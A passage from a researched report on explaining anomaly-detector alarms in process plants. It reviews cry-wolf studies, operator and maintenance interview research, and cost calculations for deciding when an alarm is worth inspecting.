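The best-documented alternative to missing explanations as a cause of disuse is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly half the alarms when half were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

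Matching works badly when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. In the earlier example, a detector caught 9.5 of ten faults, but only 8.7% of its alarms were correct. An operator who matched that rate would respond to about one alarm in eleven and, on average, to fewer than one of the 9.5 real faults. This extrapolates well below the rates that Bliss and colleagues tested, and their subjects were students in a laboratory, not plant operators. Still, it shows how low precision alone could make a sensitive detector almost worthless.

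The same arithmetic shows that the argument's conclusion is too strong. With 75% precision, an operator who matched their response rate to the precision would still respond to three quarters of the real faults the detector found. A detector loses part of its value when people ignore some of its alarms, and how much it loses depends on which alarms they ignore.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms they can check. In four laboratory experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system while also working on other tasks. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

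When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the raw data, though this took time away from another task. Being able to check greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect. The effort a check required did not affect the improvement, but the extra workload of a further task did.

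These experiments are the best evidence for a modified adoption argument, that people ignore alarms they cannot check. But Manzey and colleagues gave participants the underlying data and did not explain how the alarm system worked, so a plant might get much of the same benefit from a button that opens the right trend chart. The workload result is also a warning for control rooms, where a serious upset can bring many alarms at once and leave little time to check any of them.

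The cry-wolf effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

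Controllers could do this because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. A plant operator may likewise have noticed a rising temperature before the detector did. But an autoencoder can also detect when forty readings, each within its usual range, form an unusual combination, which the operator is much less likely to have noticed. So the air traffic result is reassuring mainly for faults that operators can see on their existing screens.

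Air traffic data also show why an unanswered alarm does not prove distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many of those alerts were very brief. In a plant's records, too, an unanswered alarm might have cleared by itself, or the operator might already have dealt with it. An unanswered alarm is evidence for the adoption argument only if it deserved a response.

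### Data, work orders and responsibility

Poor data can keep a detector out of use before anybody asks for an explanation. Di Bonito and colleagues attribute many of the difficulties of AI in process engineering to a lack of explainability and transparency. But they cite scarce and heavily biased datasets, and companies that very rarely share real data, as reasons explainable AI is still at such an early stage in the field. The same shortage affects ordinary detectors, because a plant with records of only three pump failures will struggle to show that any detector works on its pumps.

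An alarm can also be correct and clear but lead to no repair. Suppose a detector warns that a bearing is wearing out, and the control-room operator understands and believes the warning. If the operator cannot create a maintenance work order, and the alarm never reaches an engineer who can, the bearing will keep wearing. Veerappan's proposal to link alerts to work orders addresses this problem. Augury's post describes another bottleneck, a team that receives 500 alerts but can deal with only 50 in a week. Better explanations might help that team choose which 50 to deal with, but would not give it time to deal with more.

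Unclear responsibility causes similar losses. Forbes and colleagues found that the people involved with MPC often had only vague roles in monitoring it. A detector shared by data scientists and the maintenance department could easily have the same problem.

A plant can find out which of these causes applies by following a sample of alarms from the screen to the repair and noting where the response to each one stopped. Explanations are worth trying if the response usually stopped because an operator couldn't tell what the alarm meant. If alarms were usually passed on but then sat in someone's inbox, the plant has a problem other than missing explanations.

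### Systems that people use anyway

People rely on some alarms that come with almost no explanation. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as alarms that users cannot check against other information. Most people who hear a smoke alarm do not know how the sensor works, but they know what hazard it is for and usually what to do next. Staff who see an anomaly score of 4.5 learn neither the hazard nor the response, which suggests that they may need to know what an alarm means more than how the detector computed it.

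Complex detectors are in service too. The petrochemical company in Li and colleagues' survey had launched its deep-learning system across its equipment service, and *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* describes engine-monitoring systems, such as Honeywell Ensemble, that analyse live data to predict component failures. These cases show that companies will install such systems, but they are weaker evidence that technicians use them, because technicians decide separately whether to act on an alarm.

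In other systems, users can already compare actual readings with those the model expects. MPC displays can include predicted values, and the Boxberg prototype compared signals with their expected values. Such systems can help test whether missing explanations keep detectors out of use. If staff can see the expected and actual readings and still ignore the alarms, adding another explanation is unlikely to be enough. The Boxberg prototype cannot provide that test because it never ran live.

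### Staff who followed the model they could not interpret

The most striking evidence against the adoption argument comes from a field experiment at a fashion company. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees who decide how many products to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

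Employees received recommendations from a simple algorithm for half the decisions and from a machine-learning model for the other half. The simple algorithm took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, while the model used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Employees could follow the logic of the simple algorithm but not that of the model. The adoption argument implies that they would prefer the one they understood.

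Employees accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret, and their results were better when they used it. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing similarly, so they attribute the difference to how people used them. When employees overruled the simple algorithm, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made these decisions. They identified a habit they call overconfident troubleshooting. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, employees came up with an explanation, decided the algorithm had missed something, and overruled it. They had no such explanation for the machine-learning model's recommendations, and so no basis for disputing them.

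But the employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. Brown reports that the researchers thought the combination of this peer involvement and the staff's inability to interrogate the model mattered. The experiment therefore cannot show that opacity alone increases acceptance. The peer effect is consistent with the petrochemical survey, where trust in the system was closely associated with trust in the people behind it.

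*Believing in Analytics*, a study of another retailer by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, points the other way. It examined whether managers at Zara followed software's price recommendations for clearance sales. A summary by IESE Business School reports that Zara revised its dashboards to give managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved. Those who had overruled the software most then followed it more often. The new dashboards made the results of managers' decisions clearer, and the summary does not attribute the change in behavior to a better view of how the algorithm worked. A plant could similarly tell operators what the repair crew found after each alarm.

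Overconfident troubleshooting could well occur in a control room. An experienced operator who sees that a detector relied mostly on one thermometer may remember that it has given faulty readings before and dismiss the alarm. Sometimes that will be an expensive mistake. But in the sensor-drift example, dismissing the alarm would be the right decision about the bearing, and the operator could make it only because the explanation identified the thermometer.

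Other features of the retail experiment apply less well to plants. Its interpretable algorithm was a simple rule that employees could follow from start to finish, whereas explaining an autoencoder adds information but leaves the model complex. Shop staff also had to choose a quantity before they knew how much would sell, while a plant operator can often send someone to look at the machine. A wrong decision in a plant may injure people as well as lose revenue.

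The biggest difference is how often the advice should be followed. At Tapestry, employees did better when they overruled the algorithm less. If staff accepted every alarm from the detector with 8.7% precision, most of their inspections would find no fault. An explanation that led them to reject most of those alarms would lower acceptance but still be a success, provided they still accepted the correct ones. Experiments on decision quality, such as those with factory inspectors, have to measure whether they do.

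## What control-room operators need an explanation to tell them

Plants already have rules about what an operator should be able to find out about an alarm. The best known are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide first issued in 1999 by a British-based association of equipment users. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022) is the international standard. It is adapted from ISA-18.2, and its terms and practices were meant to be consistent with EEMUA 191.

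ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for problems that need a timely response, so Siemens (2021) concludes in a white paper that nobody should configure an alarm that needs no response. Engineers therefore review whether each alarm is justified before it goes into service, a step called rationalisation. According to ISA (2016), the American society behind the standard, they document the alarm's set point, cause, consequence and operator action. exida adds the time available to respond, and Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* also lists confirmation, which presumably means how to check that the alarm is real. ISA-18.2 also endorses written response procedures, so an operator should be able to look up the procedure for any alarm on the screen.

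The table compares an invented entry for an ordinary alarm with what an operator learns from an anomaly score alone.

| | High-temperature alarm on a mill bearing | Anomaly score of 4.5 for the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 90 degrees | A threshold with no physical unit |
| Cause | Poor lubrication or a worn bearing | Any unusual combination of readings |
| Confirmation | Check the oil temperature | None |
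| Consequence | The bearing seizes and the mill stops | None |
| Action | Reduce the load, send a field operator | None |
| Time to respond | 15 minutes | None |

Engineers can write a response page in advance for an alarm that monitors one measurement for a known hazard. An autoencoder that covers forty signals may raise the same alarm for a clogged mill, a drifting thermometer or a new grade of coal, and no single response page fits all three. When the alarm occurs, the explanation has to supply the missing information, or at least narrow the possibilities enough for the operator to find the right page. The IEC divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and an anomaly score alone helps only with detecting.

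### Who has asked operators

Dix and colleagues conducted their Boxberg interviews in September 2023 at a simulator and training centre in Lübbenau. They presented their dashboard to a group of operators, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each while the others continued training. The five held control-room and field jobs and had from a few months to about 40 years of experience.

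The offline dashboard showed anomaly scores, signal contributions, expected-signal comparisons, similar past anomalies and the control system's own alarms from the same period. Two feedback functions let the operator confirm or reject an anomaly and attach a note to it. The five interviewees rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"), and all of them called the dashboard as a whole very helpful.

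Three Swedish studies asked operators about models that forecast product quality rather than detect faults. Operators face a similar problem with both, because they have to interpret a black box's output while running a plant. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, interviewed eight operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill after they had tried a forecasting dashboard. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, observed and interviewed ten operators during their shifts at two pulp and paper plants, then showed a prototype to five. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, designed an interface with pulp operators, interviewing five, holding workshops with six and trying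 the result on three.

The four studies had at most 48 participants in total, and some of the pulp operators may have taken part more than once. The studies are also not independent of one another, since ABB employees co-wrote all four. The EXPLAIN Project's 2025 guidebook adds recommendations, but its user results for anomaly detection are those from Boxberg. The guidebook explains that the samples are so small because experienced operators are hard to recruit and often too busy to take part.

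A bigger weakness is that the studies mostly report what operators said they would find useful. At Boxberg, operators had only 15 minutes to comment on eight elements of the dashboard, and the people questioning them had helped build it, which may have encouraged polite answers. Nobody measured whether the dashboard helped operators judge alarms better. The more reliable evidence is what operators already do, some of which researchers observed during shifts, and the mistakes they made when using a prototype.

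### Is it real, or is it a bad sensor?

Everyone interviewed at Boxberg agreed that AI may alert the operator but should never intervene by itself. The operators want to decide whether an anomaly is real before anybody acts on it.

Operators need evidence from outside the suspect reading to tell a faulty sensor from a real plant fault, as the drifting thermometer example showed. A sufficient explanation would show this evidence next to the alarm: related measurements, any ordinary alarms from the same minutes, and the date of the sensor's last calibration. If everything else looks normal, the sensor is more likely to be at fault than the plant, although a real plant fault can also appear in one signal first.

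The Boxberg dashboard supplied part of this with its list of related alarms. Operators rated the list highly because it gave them quicker access to alarms they currently have to search for by hand. Dix and colleagues had doubted that it would add anything, since the control system already shows every alarm. The ratings fit the laboratory finding by Manzey and colleagues that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them.

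None of the four studies reports showing operators an alarm caused by a faulty sensor, so it is unknown whether displays like these would let them recognise one. The problem is familiar in control rooms, though. The EXPLAIN Project lists declining data quality among the challenges operators face.

### Where is it?

All five Boxberg operators rated the signal contributions highest because the chart would help them decide where to send the field operator. Field operators liked it for the same reason. They saw no need for their own mobile app, since they already share the control-room screens.

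The answer has to use names that people recognise. Boxberg labels its equipment with KKS codes, an industry standard for power plants. The coal-pulverising system, for example, is "Q0HFC10". An experienced control-room operator can read these codes, but a new field operator cannot be expected to understand one at first glance. The operators asked for plain names, and Dix and colleagues added a decoder after the interviews. At the copper mine, the operators could not see why the model's inputs included an encoded day of the month, which corresponds to no instrument in the plant. A short list of signals, each with a plain name and a place in the plant, would be enough.

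Such a list can still mislead, because operators reason about causes and the rankings usually reflect correlation. In the interviews by Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, most operators did not understand the table of important signals at first. Those who knew less about AI tended to read "important" as "causing the predicted change". At the pulp mill, they were therefore puzzled that the model treated Kappa, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, as important for predicting Kappa. Operators see Kappa as a result of the cooking process, not as its own cause, but a data scientist would not be surprised, because the latest value is usually a good guide to the next one.

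The same confusion could easily arise with a fault detector. Suppose an oil cooler clogs and a bearing downstream runs hot. The bearing temperature may have the largest signal contribution because it is furthest from its expected value, but the fault is in the cooler. Calling the list "readings furthest from normal" would be more accurate than calling it "causes" or "important signals". The ranking is still useful because it led operators in the Swedish study to look at the high-ranked sensors first, which is a reasonable way to start a search.

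Most participants also thought that the model, which could only forecast, would adjust the important variables by itself. An operator who believes that might leave a problem uncorrected while waiting for the software to fix it, so a display should state plainly that the detector only monitors the plant.

### How does it differ from normal?

Most of the Boxberg operators rated the expected-signal comparison "absolutely helpful". Their existing screens have nothing like it, and comparing a trend with its limits by hand takes many steps.

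The pulp operators' habits suggest that the comparison should also include the variables that affect the signal. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues found that when a measurement drifts, operators plot it in one graph with those variables and look back over as much as eight hours. If one of the variables has clearly deviated, it is a likely cause. A chart of a single signal, like the one at Boxberg, supports only part of this search. The sensors on the dashboard at the mine and the pulp mill did not all fit on the screen, so operators had to find one sensor, memorise its value at a given time and scroll to the next. A single graph avoids this, but variables with different units are hard to read together.

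The Boxberg operators said that start-ups, shutdowns and changes in the quality of coal from the nearby mines cause anomalies. The display therefore needs to show the conditions assumed for the expected line, such as the load, the fuel and whether the unit is starting up.

A reading can be unusual without breaching a limit. A bearing at 77 degrees when the predicted temperature is 71 is still 13 degrees below a 90-degree alarm limit. An operator who sees the prediction but not the limit may mistake the prediction for a target and start adjusting a process that is within its permitted range. Drawing the limit on the same chart would show that the reading is unusual but still permitted.

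### How sure is the model?

Researchers seem more interested in uncertainty estimates than operators are. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook calls it crucial to communicate uncertainty so that operators can separate critical anomalies from minor fluctuations. But when Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues gave operators a panel showing the precision of past forecasts, some mistook its intervals for the range in which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, the operators generally did not use the panel to judge forecasts. The guidebook also reports that users of a mining dashboard varied in how well they understood an uncertainty band.

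Operators do care how reliable a model is. A few in the same study said they would trust the model less if its predictions were wrong. The operators who worked with Hashmati and colleagues liked statistics on how the models had improved over time. Operators may want a record of results more than a statement of probability.

For a fault detector, such a record might read "crews followed up 20 alarms like this one, and 14 led to a repair". An operator can weigh that against the cost of an inspection, but can't do the same with a score of 4.5, because the score is not a probability. With only 20 cases, though, the long-run repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The panel that operators misread was also a kind of track record, so the format matters, and none of these studies tested a simple count of confirmed alarms.

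Plain words can hide the same uncertainty. After the interviews, Dix and colleagues added a text summary to the Boxberg dashboard that describes a score above the 75th percentile as "very high". By definition, a quarter of the scores used to set the percentile get that label, regardless of how many came from real faults. Operators who keep seeing "very high" for harmless events will soon learn to discount it.

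### Has it happened before, and what fixed it?

Operators need to know whether a similar problem has happened before and what the crew did about it. This need has some of the best evidence behind it, because operators already look for the answer by hand. If the pulp operators can't explain a problem from the last eight hours of data, they go back weeks, months or even a year to find a time when the same variables behaved in the same way, and look at what the crew did then. Boxberg's operators do something similar with their shift books.

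Zhang, Methnani and colleagues built their prototype around this habit. The target for Kappa was about 30, and the prototype retrieved the five most similar past situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. They call these counterfactual explanations, although the prototype retrieved past cases rather than computing the smallest change that would alter the forecast. Four of the five operators said that past cases and signal importance together helped them most in understanding the model. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. The sample is tiny, and errors in the prototype's sensor names may have affected the answers. Nearly all participants also used the comparison panel extensively, which is better evidence than the survey.

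Some operators were dissatisfied when the readings from a past case did not closely match the current ones. They wanted to know when the case happened, whether the figures came from process sensors or the laboratory, and what outside factors were involved. Operators at Boxberg expected similar anomalies to help most when someone had already investigated them. Without a recorded cause and repair, a match shows only that the detector has reacted this way before, and that earlier alarm may have been false.

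The quality of the records depends on the operators, and the Boxberg interviewees had more concerns about feedback than about anything else on the dashboard. They worried about "chronic dissenters", colleagues who would reject every anomaly. If engineers retrained the detector on those rejections, it could stop showing real faults. The interviewees liked the idea of written notes, which reminded them of the shift book, but expected that several people would leave conflicting explanations of the same anomaly.

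The EXPLAIN Project recommends giving more weight to feedback from experienced people and, where expertise is crucial, accepting it only from qualified users. This would filter out some beginners' mistakes, but someone who habitually disagrees with the detector may well be experienced. It would be safer to label an anomaly according to what the field operator or repair crew found, and to keep rejected anomalies visible until the operator or crew reports back.

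Operators also have to find giving feedback worthwhile. Those who worked with Hashmati and colleagues were unenthusiastic about rating predictions, and one said, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI." A note about a repair also helps operators, because the next shift can use it the same night.

### What should I do, and how long do I have?

Alarm standards call for an answer to both questions, but a fault detector rarely provides either. The Boxberg operators insisted that AI should never intervene, but that does not rule out advice. One pulp operator suggested to Hashmati and colleagues that the system might propose "something to do instead" when it disagreed with a plan.

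Those operators' favorite feature was a forecast they could experiment with. An operator drags a planned action onto the graph, such as a change in the H-factor (a measure that combines cooking time and temperature), and sees how the forecast for the next 90 minutes changes. "Today we guess a lot," said one of the three who tried it. They tried it only in a mock-up with hypothetical scenarios, so they could not judge how accurate its forecasts would be.

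Accuracy would be a serious problem, because a model trained on plant records learns which results accompanied an action, which may not be the results the action causes. Suppose crews cook difficult wood for longer, but its Kappa still ends up high. The model may then associate longer cooking with higher Kappa, although longer cooking lowers Kappa by removing lignin. An operator who relied on its forecast would adjust the cooking time in the wrong direction. Past cases have a milder version of this weakness, since a process that recovered after an action might have recovered anyway. Engineers would need to check such a tool against process responses they already know before anyone used it for advice.

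A more modest option is to link the fault detector's display to the plant's existing response procedures. Once the signal contributions point to the mill bearing, the display could link to the procedure for a hot bearing, which already sets out the consequence and the action. The four studies did not test this, but an advantage is that the plant's own engineers wrote and reviewed the advice. It would not help with a fault that nobody had anticipated.

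The time available to respond has received the least attention. The pulp forecasts show when Kappa is likely to leave its range, but the Boxberg dashboard had no equivalent. A rough estimate is often possible. If the bearing is at 77 degrees and rising by 2 degrees an hour, it will reach 90 in six and a half hours. At 2 degrees a minute, it will take six and a half minutes. Both cases could start with the same anomaly score, but the first leaves time for an inspection and the second calls for an immediate response. The estimate assumes a steady rise, so it overstates the time left if the heating accelerates.

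### Quick answers and full ones

An operator can't study six answers in a few minutes. The EXPLAIN Project recommends combining several kinds of explanation but warns against overwhelming people with unnecessary alerts. Boxberg's screens are already quite full, and the operators there preferred the dashboard on a separate screen or available when needed. Pulp operators told Hashmati and colleagues they wanted communication with the AI to be brief and direct.

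The usual compromise is to show an overview first and details on request, which is how operators in the mining and pulp study already used their control systems. For an urgent alarm, the overview could be one line with the equipment name, the largest deviation and a link to the response procedure. Past cases and longer trends can wait until the operator has time. But the Boxberg operators rated the elements on a training day, with no alarm to deal with, so their ratings cannot show which ones operators would open during a real upset.

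According to the guidebook, experts mainly want to verify an alarm quickly, while less experienced operators need guidance on what to do. At Boxberg, the field operator is usually less experienced than the operator at the desk, so a display designed only for the desk operator would not meet the field operator's needs. Adding a plain name next to a KKS code is an easy improvement that barely inconveniences experts. Suggesting actions is riskier, because a novice is less likely to notice when a suggestion is wrong.

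Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues also found that operators in the same crew may have quite different strategies, and they recommend displays that people can adjust. Adjustable settings work well for trend charts but less well for alarm thresholds, though one Boxberg operator asked for an adjustable threshold. If the evening shift sets the threshold high to avoid interruptions and the night shift doesn't notice, the night shift may miss an alarm it would have wanted.

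## What maintenance staff and engineers need from an explanation

A control-room operator who believes an alarm about a mill bearing can reduce the load and send a colleague to look at it. The maintenance engineer then has to decide whether and when to stop the mill and open it. The engineer may have days or weeks to decide, but a mistake is expensive. Opening the mill requires a crew, stops production and may mean replacing the bearing, while leaving it running risks a breakdown.

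Pashami and colleagues propose four purposes for explanations in maintenance: identifying the fault, understanding its consequences, planning the repair, and finding out why the fault occurred so that it does not happen again. This list is their argument in a position paper, not a survey of what staff asked for. They also argue that the most popular method, feature importance (another name for signal contributions), does not help with trust, judging how serious a fault is, or working out complicated repairs. Their criticism does not cover finding the fault, which is what the Boxberg operators valued signal contributions for.

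### Finding the right part

Different faults can have similar symptoms. As Pashami and colleagues point out, staff who pick the wrong cause often replace a healthy part, so the plant pays for a repair and the machine fails anyway.

A hot mill bearing may be worn or short of grease, or its oil cooler may be clogged. Each fault needs a different repair, but the signal contributions may look similar for all three. To choose a repair, the engineer needs to know which component is failing, how it is failing (the failure mode) and the evidence against the alternatives. For example, if the oil is already too warm when it leaves the cooler, the cooler is the first thing to check.

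Signal contributions are even less useful when a detector monitors a machine through a single vibration sensor, because that sensor accounts for the whole score. The useful information is in the frequencies. Each ball that rolls over a damaged spot on a bearing's outer ring causes a small shock. In a simple bearing with $n$ balls of diameter $d$, whose centres follow a circle of diameter $D$, on a shaft that turns $f$ times a second, the number of shocks per second is about

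$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

In a bearing with nine balls, $d/D = 0.2$ (ball diameter over pitch diameter) and a shaft turning 25 times a second, a defect on the outer race causes vibration at 90 hertz. An unbalanced shaft mostly causes vibration once per turn, at 25 hertz. If an explanation traces the fault score to 90 hertz, the engineer has reason to order a bearing, but if it traces the score to 25 hertz, the shaft may only need balancing. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of putting explanations into the user's language, in which a model is trained on the raw signal but its output is explained in terms of frequencies.

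### How serious it is and how long the part will last

An anomaly score does not measure damage. A harmless thermometer fault can produce a higher score than the first crack in a bearing. The engineer needs estimates of the fault's severity, what else it could damage, and the part's remaining useful life (the time until the part can no longer do its job).

The most useful number for scheduling a repair would be the probability of failure before the next planned stop, because a single figure for remaining life is not enough to set a date. Suppose the estimate is 30 days and the mill's next planned stop is in 20. Stopping now would cost €8,000 more than waiting, and a breakdown would cost €50,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of a breakdown before the planned stop is below 8,000/50,000, or 16%. An estimate of 30 days is compatible with a 5% chance or a 30% chance, depending on how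 uncertain it is. The expected cost of waiting is €2,500 at 5%, so the engineer should wait, but €15,000 at 30%, so the engineer should stop the mill now.

That probability is hard to get right. Pashami and colleagues note that developers have often built remaining-life methods on controlled experiments with faults chosen in advance, and that identical machines in similar conditions can wear at quite different rates. Checking a prediction also requires waiting for the part to reach the end of its life, which can take years. Signal contributions can provide some warning before then. If the model bases an estimate of 30 days on one signal and the next day's estimate of 29 days on another, Pashami and colleagues suggest that the model may be unreliable.

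### Planning the repair and writing the work order

Some repairs need little planning because the crew replaces a self-contained unit. For others, the planner has to weigh the fault against production targets, available staff and other repairs. Pashami and colleagues argue that explanations should show which factors the model already accounts for. If the remaining-life estimate assumes today's load and the plant will raise output next week, the planner has to allow for a shorter life. If the estimate already includes the increase, correcting for it again would schedule the repair earlier than necessary.

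The work order also has to make sense to a technician who never saw the alarm. An invented example might read: "Mill 3, drive-end bearing, suspected outer-ring damage. Vibration at 90 hertz has tripled in five weeks at unchanged load. Estimated 10% chance of failure before the April stop. Inspect the ring before fitting the new bearing." The technician can confirm or refute the suspected damage, and the finding can go into the records for the next similar case. A work order reading only "Anomaly score 4.5, please investigate" wouldn't tell the technician which part to inspect or what damage to look for.

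ZKG's *Exciting AI-driven vibration monitoring unveiled at Swedish Maintenance Day Event* describes a warning, based on vibration data, about a screw conveyor in a washing press at the Swedish pulp producer Södra Cell. A manual inspection found a damaged belt, and the crew fixed it during a scheduled stop. Engineers then used the vibration data again to check that the repair had worked. The account comes from a talk by a Södra engineer and a co-founder of Viking Analytics, which sells one of the monitoring tools, so it is a selected success, but even here it took an inspection to identify the damaged part.

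### Preventing the next failure

To prevent a fault from recurring, engineers need to know whether the cause is the way people use the machine, a weak design, or a badly placed sensor that picks up the damage too late. They can't determine this from an explanation of why the detector raised a single alarm.

Comparing many similar machines is more informative than studying one. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how long things last, can also use data from machines that have not failed yet. Pashami and colleagues want explanations of such models to show what distinguishes high-risk machines from low-risk ones, and the smallest change that would move a machine into the safer group. These explanations require operating histories and repair findings as well as sensor readings, and the correlations they show may not be causal. If mills that use wet coal lose more bearings,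 moisture may be the cause, but those mills may also be the oldest. An engineer would want to rule out age as the cause before paying for drier coal.

### When an inspection pays

The value of an explanation depends on what staff would do without it. Suppose an inspection costs €2,000 and a missed failure costs €50,000. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is real, inspecting pays when

$$p \times 50{,}000 > 2{,}000,\quad\text{so when } p > 4\%$$

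At the 8.7% precision of the detector in the earlier example, every alarm is worth inspecting, even though most are false. If an explanation helps engineers pick out a fifth of the alarms, of which 40% are real, and they dismiss the rest, they inspect 20 of every 100 alarms and find 8 of the 8.7 faults. Averaged over all the alarms raised, inspections then cost €400 per alarm and missed faults cost 0.007 × €50,000 = €350.

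A misleading explanation could instead leave half the faults among the alarms that engineers dismiss. The table compares the options.

| What the plant does | Inspections per 100 alarms | Faults missed per 100 alarms | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 8.7 | €4,350 |
| Inspects every alarm | 100 | 0 | €2,000 |
| Inspects the fifth picked out by a good explanation | 20 | 0.7 | €750 |
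| Inspects the fifth picked out by a misleading one | 20 | 4.35 | €2,575 |

Compared with having no explanation, the good explanation saves €1,250 per alarm and the misleading one adds €575. The misleading one could easily pass for a success, because about 22% of inspections would find a fault, up from 8.7%, and the crew would make far fewer wasted trips. But 5.4% of the dismissed alarms are real, which is above the 4% threshold. Engineers would discover this only by inspecting a sample of the dismissed alarms or waiting for breakdowns. With these costs, the explanation does more harm than good once more than about 37% of the faults are among the dismissed alarms.

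The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the fault in time to prevent the failure, and that every uninspected fault causes a failure. It leaves out the cost of repair. If inspections prevented only half the failures, the threshold would rise from 4% to 8%, and inspecting every alarm would barely pay. An explanation could then be valuable even if it ruled out no alarms, because an inspector who knows which part to examine is more likely to find the damage. The second assumption probably overstates the danger of dismissing alarms, since a slowly growing fault will often raise another alarm before the machine breaks down.

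The result changes when inspections are cheap. If a field operator can check the machine for €100, inspecting every alarm costs €100 per alarm. Inspecting only the alarms picked out by the good explanation costs €20 plus the same €350 for missed faults, or €370 per alarm. With these figures, using the explanation to dismiss alarms saves money only if an inspection costs more than about €440. An explanation is valuable only if it improves decisions, so a plant may not need one when a quick inspection can show whether there is a fault.

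The opposite can happen when failures are less serious. If a missed failure costs €20,000, inspecting an alarm saves money only when the chance of a fault is above 10%. Without an explanation, the plant should therefore ignore this detector, at a cost of €1,740 per alarm in missed faults. With the good explanation, the plant can inspect only the selected fifth of alarms, which cuts the cost to €540 per alarm and makes the detector worth using.

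### Vibration analysts

Some teams get so many alarms that inspecting every one would be unaffordable at any plausible price. ZKG reports that Södra Cell's 3,000 wireless vibration sensors produce about 1,100 alarms a week for two engineers. If each engineer spent 40 hours a week on alarms alone, they would have just over four minutes per alarm. At €2,000 per inspection, checking every alarm on site would cost €2.2 million a week. The engineers therefore have to screen alarms at their desks first, and an explanation is useful if it helps them decide which few to inspect.

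The EXPLAIN Project, whose partners included Södra's parent group and Viking Analytics, describes the vibration analyst's goals as fewer surprises, less downtime, better-timed maintenance and helping operators understand possible incidents. Its profile of the analyst lists two main difficulties: choosing alarm settings and finding the source of an anomaly. Engineers at Södra face the first, since they often set thresholds by intuition and have to update them frequently. For the second, the project recommends showing which frequencies most affected the score, along with past cases, operating context and a measure of uncertainty. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, the project gathered requirements by observing and interviewing experts across eight use cases. The analyst's profile does not give the number of interviewees, so it is weaker evidence than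 the small operator studies.

Analysts also help to build the models. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes an analyst who checks which measurements influenced a particular prediction. If one has far too much influence or none, the analyst can report it to the machine-learning engineer, who corrects the model. Feature importance suits this job well, despite its weaknesses for planning repairs. An analyst may therefore want a ranking of measurements during development and a comparison with past cases once the model is raising alarms.

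Viking's tool, which works without manually set thresholds, reportedly saved Södra's engineers two to three hours of analysis a day while covering only 5% of the sensors. The saving cannot grow in proportion to coverage, because full coverage would then save 40 to 60 hours a day, far more than two people work. The trial may have covered the most troublesome machines. The report also does not separate the effect of explanations from that of better alarm selection.

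### What people in different jobs ask for

There is little interview evidence from the mechanics who open the machines. Researchers have mostly spoken to engineers, managers and data scientists.

The largest set of interviews comes from Siemens. Decker and colleagues spoke to 36 people for 45 to 60 minutes each, 21 from Siemens and the rest from start-ups, research institutes and other organisations. The interviewees included 11 data scientists but only two service technicians and one industrial process expert. Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) summarises the differences between roles. Developers use explanations for debugging and testing, while domain experts want to know which components are relevant and understand the overall logic. Service technicians want to know how certain the system is and what caused an alarm, and want to be able to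 look into the details.

Decker and colleagues also list what people who monitor such systems need, including the type of error, its root cause, its urgency, a recommended action and what will happen if nobody acts. A maintenance engineer needs to know similar things about a bearing. However, the two technicians look after machine-learning and IT systems, and the listed errors are software errors, so the similarity is suggestive but is not evidence from machine maintenance.

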